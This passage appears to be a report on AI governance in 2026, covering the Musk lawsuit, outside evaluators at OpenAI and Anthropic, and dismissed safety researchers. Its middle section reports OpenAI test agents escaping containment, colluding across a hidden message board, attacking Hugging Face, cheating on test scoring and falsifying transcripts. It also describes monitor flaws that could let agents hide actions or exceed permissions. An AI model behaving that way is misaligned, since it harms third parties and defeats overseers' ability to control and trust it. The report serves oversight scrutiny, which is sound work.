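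Someone who funds an AI nonprofit today could avoid much of the argument over standing that Musk faced by signing a gift agreement that states the gift's purpose and conditions and gives the donor a right to information. Even then, few donors could afford a case like his unless they were large or well organised.

### Lawsuits as a way to check oversight

The lawsuit obtained evidence that a voluntary review was unlikely to publish, such as Brockman's private notes. A board cannot refuse a court order for relevant documents merely because they are embarrassing. Witnesses who had spoken to WilmerHale in confidence now had to testify in public, under penalty of perjury. From 4 May, anyone could listen to the proceedings live through the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* page.

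But this evidence came two and a half years after the dismissal, too late to affect the decisions that mattered most. Altman had already regained his board seat and OpenAI had completed its restructuring, so directors could not have used Murati's testimony when deciding whether to approve either one.

Musk also had his own interests in the case. The judge ruled that his position at xAI was "highly relevant" to his credibility and possible financial incentives. The Ringer (2026) cites reports that he proposed a settlement to OpenAI's founders two days before the trial. When Brockman rejected it, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". If they had settled, the public might never have heard the testimony. A competitor has the money and determination to pursue a case for years, but he is free to drop it when that suits him.

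A trial is also limited to the questions that the parties' claims raise and the evidence that the rules allow. Gonzalez Rogers limited testimony about WilmerHale's investigation and, for similar reasons, barred witnesses from revealing that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to OpenAI's restructuring. Her rulings were fair to the parties, but they prevented the jurors from comparing the private investigation, the state reviews and the witnesses' accounts.

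The rest of the lawsuit will probably reveal less about OpenAI's oversight. The remaining claims mainly concern competition, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft unlawfully restricted rivals such as xAI, and the judge has expressed doubts about these claims. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. The talks are confidential, and the mediator will tell the court only whether they took place and whether they resolved the case.

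## METR and Redwood Research: outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts the wave of admissions about similar failures that followed. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI.

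Critics now doubted that OpenAI could control its own systems, a question a law firm is poorly placed to answer. OpenAI turned to technical researchers from two nonprofits: METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They entered as visitors with a short list of questions. By the end of the year, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises for longer periods, though on very different terms.

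### The investigations published on 26 August

OpenAI published the results of its own investigation on 26 August, the same day as the outsiders (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs what the agents did, explains why OpenAI's safeguards failed and sets out how the company means to prevent a repeat. OpenAI hired advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate the main findings. This was an internal inquiry with outside help, because OpenAI decided what to examine and wrote the report.

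*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work by three people at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. METR's edition of the report adds that Greenblatt was working for METR under contract, so this was closer to a METR investigation than a joint one. The team had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by the team's estimate.

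The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July that covered seven questions, including which models were involved, what they had been told to do, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a fair question, although a "yes" would shift some of the blame from OpenAI's training to the design of the test. The investigators found that many of the assigned tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

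A day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder, the list included the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. OpenAI granted part of this. The team received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had improvised. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model mainly responsible, an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to rely on OpenAI to supply the data they asked for.

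At first OpenAI also chose which transcripts the investigators saw, supplying about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts that more or less overlapped, selected by a simple rule designed to catch every agent that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Investigators who depend on a company for documents seldom have such a good way to check whether it has withheld any. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review gives the number of documents the lawyers read but describes no comparable check.

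Wijk and colleagues concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents recognised that their actions were out of bounds. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the team found were small, obvious trials, but they matter for every later investigation because transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did.

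The investigators reported that they could read only a fraction of the material, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and their summaries often adopted the point of view of the agents under investigation. The team could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) rightly concludes from this that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study", but three people reading unaided for six days would have covered far less, and critics know about these problems only because the investigators described them.

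### What the outsiders were not asked

The larger limitation of the August investigation was its scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The seven questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, whether the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI had investigated the incident well and planned adequate remedies.

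The period the investigators covered included 27 June, when OpenAI staff decided to let suspicious activity continue, but the investigators could not answer questions about that decision. Outsiders therefore still depend on OpenAI to explain who knew about the warnings and who decided to carry on. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

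OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the outside evaluators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. In exchange, the evaluators could open the report with a statement on whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The redactions they noted include some context on how the main model was trained and used, which OpenAI withheld as intellectual property.

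OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report, says OpenAI made changes to these itself. The draft's three authors say they made the edits in response to feedback. This difference matters because authors can refuse a comment but not a redaction, though readers cannot tell how free these three felt to refuse, since they hoped to be invited back for more data.

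### A pilot at OpenAI with stricter terms

Meanwhile, METR and Redwood were trying a closer arrangement. Until then, METR had mostly worked from outside. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet and received written answers to some of its questions. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a joint exercise earlier in the year, for which four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. One METR employee had also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring.

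From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI attacking the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could study internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued computers never left the premises.

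In three weeks, two outside evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system OpenAI relied on to notice misbehaviour. Another could have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get round security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Finding such serious flaws in so little time is a good argument for letting outsiders in.

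OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. They told readers about that condition and said they expected more transparency in future. Readers therefore know that something may be missing but, unlike in August, have no statement about whether it matters.

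### The September pledges and Anthropic's agreement

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

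The negotiations that followed were harder. As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people Reuters interviewed for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

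Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over full reports, and that its standard practice allows evaluators to disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the terms of the summer pilot, unless it had since changed its practice.

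On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

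Three kinds of information stay off limits: customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Excluding customer data is easy to justify. If Anthropic ever hired a law firm to investigate its chief executive, the findings would normally be privileged, so METR could not read them. Excluding architecture details may sometimes hinder METR's main task, since what a company regards as a trade secret can also help to show how dangerous a model is.

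These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood had at OpenAI over the summer, but they apply to only one evaluator. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level, where evaluators examine a narrow subject and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Only METR is at the top level. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, but the two had not settled the terms when they announced the partnership.

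METR has since published two reviews of chapters in Anthropic's August risk report, one dated 20 October on misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intend) and one dated 5 November on the automation of AI research. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so these reviews are not yet evidence of what embedding adds. A finding about something Anthropic had not chosen to write about would be better evidence.

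### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The company links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

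| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; staff contacts need OpenAI's approval |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Covers that run only; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
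| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

The terms differ between assessors, and Apollo's are the best documented. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can tell readers how that affects what they can judge.

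Conversations with staff are more restricted. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team has been ignoring a certain alarm. Apollo can publish this only if it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This procedure protects the company against gossip, and a formal statement by OpenAI is easier to hold against it later than an anonymous remark. But the engineer must first be able to talk to Apollo in confidence. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone who is not on the approved list approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and the people with the most to report may be the least willing to accept that condition.

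Altman had promised the assessors access like an employee's, but they have less than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded evaluations exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

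In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors and thinks the projects are worthwhile. His main criticism is that the programme does not provide the employee-level access Altman promised. He also criticises it because none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That gap matters more than the length of the contracts. The assessors may learn a lot about how OpenAI's models behave, but people made the 27 June decision, and an assessor who studies only models would not find another like it.

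### How this compares with a law firm's review

WilmerHale examined what people at OpenAI had said and done, while METR, Redwood and Apollo mostly examine AI systems. A law firm could not have found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring system, and METR's researchers have no particular skill in judging whether a chief executive misled his directors. The Hugging Face incident called for both kinds of investigation, because it began with a technical failure but how far it went also depended on what managers did with the warnings. No outsider has published an investigation of the managers' actions.

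The evaluators have published far more than the lawyers did. The public has only OpenAI's own short summary of the WilmerHale review. Wijk and colleagues wrote and signed their own report, described their sources and listed their doubts, so other researchers can dispute specific claims. They could do this because of the terms they negotiated, not because they are evaluators. The summer pilot, with a full report for the company and a summary for everyone else, was closer to what law firms usually do.

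A law firm depends on its client's fees. METR takes no fees for its assessments and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need OpenAI's money. But it does need OpenAI's permission to study its models. METR exists to study the most advanced models and could do much less if their developers stopped giving it access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even when they aren't paying it.

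Goodfire's independence is easier to question. Mowshowitz writes that its assignment looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour. METR has an older link to Paul Christiano, one of OpenAI's overseers. It began as a team within his Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023, almost three years before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. This link belongs in the conflict disclosures that assessors make under OpenAI's rules, though it is not evidence of bias.

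### Objections to embedded evaluators

Some critics think there are too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Krell answers that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

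The August investigation supports him, since three people could not get through the evidence without help from an unreliable AI model. But the summer pilot produced useful results with two people. A small team can do a narrow task well, such as looking for holes in one system, but it cannot give general assurance that a company is safe, and its results become misleading if the company presents them as that kind of assurance. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, was more enthusiastic. He thought it rare for a company to volunteer for such scrutiny and hoped others would follow.

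Companies have a reasonable case for confidentiality. An embedded evaluator may learn how a developer trains its best model and then go to work for a competitor. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer would be right to ask about the incidents. These risks justify secure offices, company laptops and waiting periods before an evaluator moves to a competitor. They are a weaker reason to keep evaluators away from employees who want to speak to them, because those employees already know the secrets and the evaluators have signed agreements not to reveal them.

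Confidentiality rules can also discourage staff from talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. All three have since criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at the company he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they needed to when Altman had already promised it publicly. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know from the inside how it deals with outside evaluators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who saw them will probably hesitate to tell an evaluator anything that is not on the approved list.

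OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement. Under the contracts, the evaluators can tell the public if OpenAI withholds evidence from Apollo or Anthropic redacts a METR report, and the company then has to defend its decision. A developer that ended an evaluator's access after a critical report would also damage its reputation. But that risk protects evaluators only while people are paying attention, and a company that expects a very damaging finding may prefer the criticism for ending access. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by developers, RBC-Ukraine reports. The White House accord commits its signatories to independent assessments without specifying how they should work. Unless legislators require such audits, evaluators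 have no right to continue without the developer's consent.

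## Dismissed researchers: Google in 2020 and 2021, OpenAI in 2026

Outside evaluators and directors depend on a company's staff for information. If managers can dismiss the employees who provide it and nobody else reviews the reasons, fewer employees will speak up. Google faced complaints of this kind in 2020 and 2021, when two leaders of its AI ethics team lost their jobs, as did OpenAI in autumn 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers.

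In WilmerHale's review, lawyers hired by directors investigated a chief executive. In the Google cases and the 2026 OpenAI case, managers investigated people who worked under them. Employers have a right to do this, and companies with valuable secrets sometimes have to. But the employees may have criticised the managers who judge their conduct.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Google was building such models, and managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

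Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what exactly they had objected to. She wrote that if Google would not tell her, she would work out a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group, criticising Google's record on diversity. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and had made it effective immediately because of the email to the group. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers a day before its deadline, although the rules required two weeks. Colleagues replied that reviewers often approved papers at short notice.

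The two sides mostly agree about what happened, but disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave is a resignation and whether Google applied its review rules to Gebru as it did to everyone else. Google could have answered the second question from its own publication records.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. On 9 December the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised in a memo that Axios published, and promised to review the circumstances that had led to Gebru's departure. Dean told staff on 19 February 2021 that the review was over, but did not share its findings. He said Google would tie senior executives' performance ratings partly to diversity goals, streamline its process for approving research papers, adopt new procedures for sensitive departures and assign more people to staff retention. He conceded that Google should have handled the matter with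 more sensitivity.

Uber also published reforms without findings in 2017, but an outside law firm drafted them and the board adopted them. At Google, the executive who announced the outcome had defended the company's treatment of Gebru in December. The new procedures for departures suggest that the reviewers disliked how Google handled Gebru's. Outsiders still do not know whether the reviewers thought she had resigned, or whether managers had blocked the paper because it was inconvenient.

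### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

In January 2021, while the review was under way, Google locked Mitchell out of her work account. Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Google said the account had been used to move thousands of files and share them with several external accounts. It dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, the day Dean announced the policy changes. The company said it had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

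Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity, and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Her explanation and Google's could both be true. An employee may break a security rule while collecting evidence against her managers, and they may enforce the rule more strictly because of what she collected. To find out whether Google did this, an investigator would have to compare Mitchell's case with those of employees who had moved similar files for other reasons, and Google published no such comparison.

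Samy Bengio, the research manager both women had reported to, resigned that April. By then, Google had completed two internal reviews, and nobody outside the company could read either.

### The leak investigation at OpenAI

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 all worked on safety. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Jasmine Wang co-led the programme that prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier AI development so safety research can catch up.

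They shared a concern about chain-of-thought monitoring. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can read this text to catch misbehaviour. Newer designs might do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue such designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had drafted a similar proposal. He was also one of the Hugging Face investigators, so Korbak had to deal with him for work.

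On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had set these chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

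Greenblatt and the three researchers deny giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of being the publication's source. If the investigation did not find the leaker, OpenAI may have dismissed the researchers for other things it discovered during the search.

### The two accounts

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and referred to a pattern of misconduct. It did not specify what the information was or how they had mishandled it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company later told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.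 On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders added that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. Financial Express printed the full statement, which does not describe the breach.

The researchers say that OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Each of them recalls a different spoken one.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, as the researcher recalls it | The researcher's answer | Records that could settle it |
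|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | The policies in force that summer, and his messages on OpenAI's Slack |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first | The authorisation, and the version he shared |
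| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Her requests to the IT department, and the mailbox's access log |

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox itself. Wang's dismissal is the hardest to understand from outside, because OpenAI played down the reason Wang says it gave her and did not offer another.

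The accounts of Korbak's dismissal also differ. He says OpenAI dismissed him over his dealings with METR, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident when it spoke to Fortune. Both statements could be true if a manager spoke loosely in the exit meeting. The difference could also mean that OpenAI settled on its reasons later.

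### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not identified a policy, a document or a recipient, though it could do so without revealing a secret. For example, it could say that an employee sent a description of an unreleased model's design to someone outside the company on a certain date, in breach of a rule the employee had acknowledged. Google gave roughly this much detail about Mitchell. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable and also protects the people dismissed. But the researchers have given up some of that privacy themselves, and Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

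The researchers have not proved their case either. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that he believed OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The timing and the people involved make his suspicion reasonable, but he has published no document linking his warnings to the decision. The researchers also have not published the authorisation Balesni describes or Wang's requests to the IT department, though they may no longer have access to these records.

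Korbak and Balesni's Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically, which destroyed the best evidence of what the two told Greenblatt. The chats will probably not help OpenAI, Korbak or Balesni show whether secrets were passed on in them. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and people who discuss AI safety incidents have good reasons to fear hackers.

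OpenAI's best argument that it didn't punish the researchers merely for alarming opinions is that it had tolerated far louder dissent. The researchers' own letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for a slower pace of development. While at OpenAI, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so.

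On the other hand, these three did more than sign a petition. They worked with outsiders who could publish findings about OpenAI, and they were campaigning against a kind of model design that might be commercially valuable. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. A company may tolerate a critical post but still want to get rid of an employee who helps an outside investigator see more.

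An earlier dismissal also counts against OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher it dismissed in 2024, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. His case also involved sharing a document with outside researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds Aschenbrenner's account credible, points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action had led to his dismissal, and that this made the company look worse. OpenAI may therefore have decided to explain less this time.

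Balesni has raised the possibility that the investigation was simply done badly, which would suit neither side. He said part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Investigators looking for a leaker who find deleted messages can easily conclude too much, especially if managers already distrust the people involved. An independent reviewer would need to check for this as well as for retaliation. The most useful comparison would be with the other employees the security team questioned. If some of them also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated them differently.

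### The letter of 8 October

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. They addressed it to three bodies they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee; the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff who advise management; and the Mission Advisory Council, whose powers are unclear. Only the Safety and Security Committee clearly has the authority to demand records from the managers who made the decision.

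The letter recommends that OpenAI keep Altman's promise on access for outside evaluators. It also recommends that the company preserve its ability to monitor its most capable models, and not pursue developments that further reduce that ability while safety depends on it. The third recommendation is that OpenAI let its safety researchers talk openly with each other and with outside organisations, under written rules on what is permitted. The researchers also asked OpenAI to circulate the letter among staff.

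They did not ask for their jobs back, the evidence against them or an independent review, which made the letter easy for OpenAI to accept. A research leader told staff in a memo on 7 October, before the letter became public, that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. If they had asked for an outside lawyer to review the three files, the company would have had to agree or refuse.

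OpenAI replied publicly two days later, addressing two of the recommendations in some detail. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It did not promise to avoid designs that are harder to monitor. On openness, it said safety debates happened daily and that it had never fired an employee for raising concerns, but it announced no written rules for dealing with outsiders.

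OpenAI's November terms for its assessors set a limit on conversations with staff, but the researchers' comments, quoted by Mowshowitz, show that they had hoped for a more generous one.

By early December 2026, neither the Safety and Security Committee nor the rest of the board had publicly answered the letter, and OpenAI had announced no independent review. The public replies came from a spokeswoman and from research leaders, who belong to the management that the researchers were asking the board to oversee. The directors may have looked into the matter privately. Balesni says he discussed his work on monitorability with board members and senior executives, who supported it, and a director could easily confirm or correct his account.

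The researchers also mention a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a "board-level memo". They say OpenAI dismissed them without putting this allegation to them, so they could not respond. WilmerHale had criticised OpenAI's old board for dismissing Altman without giving him a chance to respond, and if the researchers are right, OpenAI's managers did much the same to them.

### Questions from Congress

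Within hours of the first report, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or spoken to safety groups. No answer had become public by early December.

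In Casar's letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. In a follow-up, Casar called the company's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning".

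OpenAI could leave questions unanswered because the Democrats, then in the minority, could not issue subpoenas. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) explain in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will gain that power on 3 January 2027. A House committee could then demand the security team's report on the three researchers, but it would first have to choose OpenAI from a long list of possible targets.

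California's attorney general may obtain evidence about the dismissals sooner. His lawsuit of 16 November concerns public safety and unfair business practices, not the dismissals, but he blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Evidence about how managers treated employees who warned them would be relevant to that claim.

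### The hotline and the exit agreements

OpenAI's employees and contractors have had an anonymous hotline since March 2024, when the board announced it with other reforms. A hotline can help a junior engineer who has seen something alarming and fears her manager. How much it helps the board depends on who reads the reports, which OpenAI did not explain in its announcement. If they go only to the legal or personnel department, management still decides what directors hear.

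Two months later, a scandal broke over OpenAI's exit agreements, in which the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI removed the relevant clauses in May 2024, The Decoder reported. That summer, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long worked on whistleblower law, told Altman he worried that the agreements might stop employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, also asked about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

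In 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni began criticising OpenAI publicly about a week after losing their jobs, and they kept doing so. Under the old agreements, they might have had to choose between speaking and keeping their equity. They must still protect confidential information, which limits how much of their case they can prove in public.

In June 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies had also asked for a "right to warn", which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR would fit the last description well.

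### What SB 53 protects

California turned part of this idea into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting certain dangers, and from making rules or contracts that prevent such reports.

The Act protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as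 a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not list journalists, outside researchers or evaluators.

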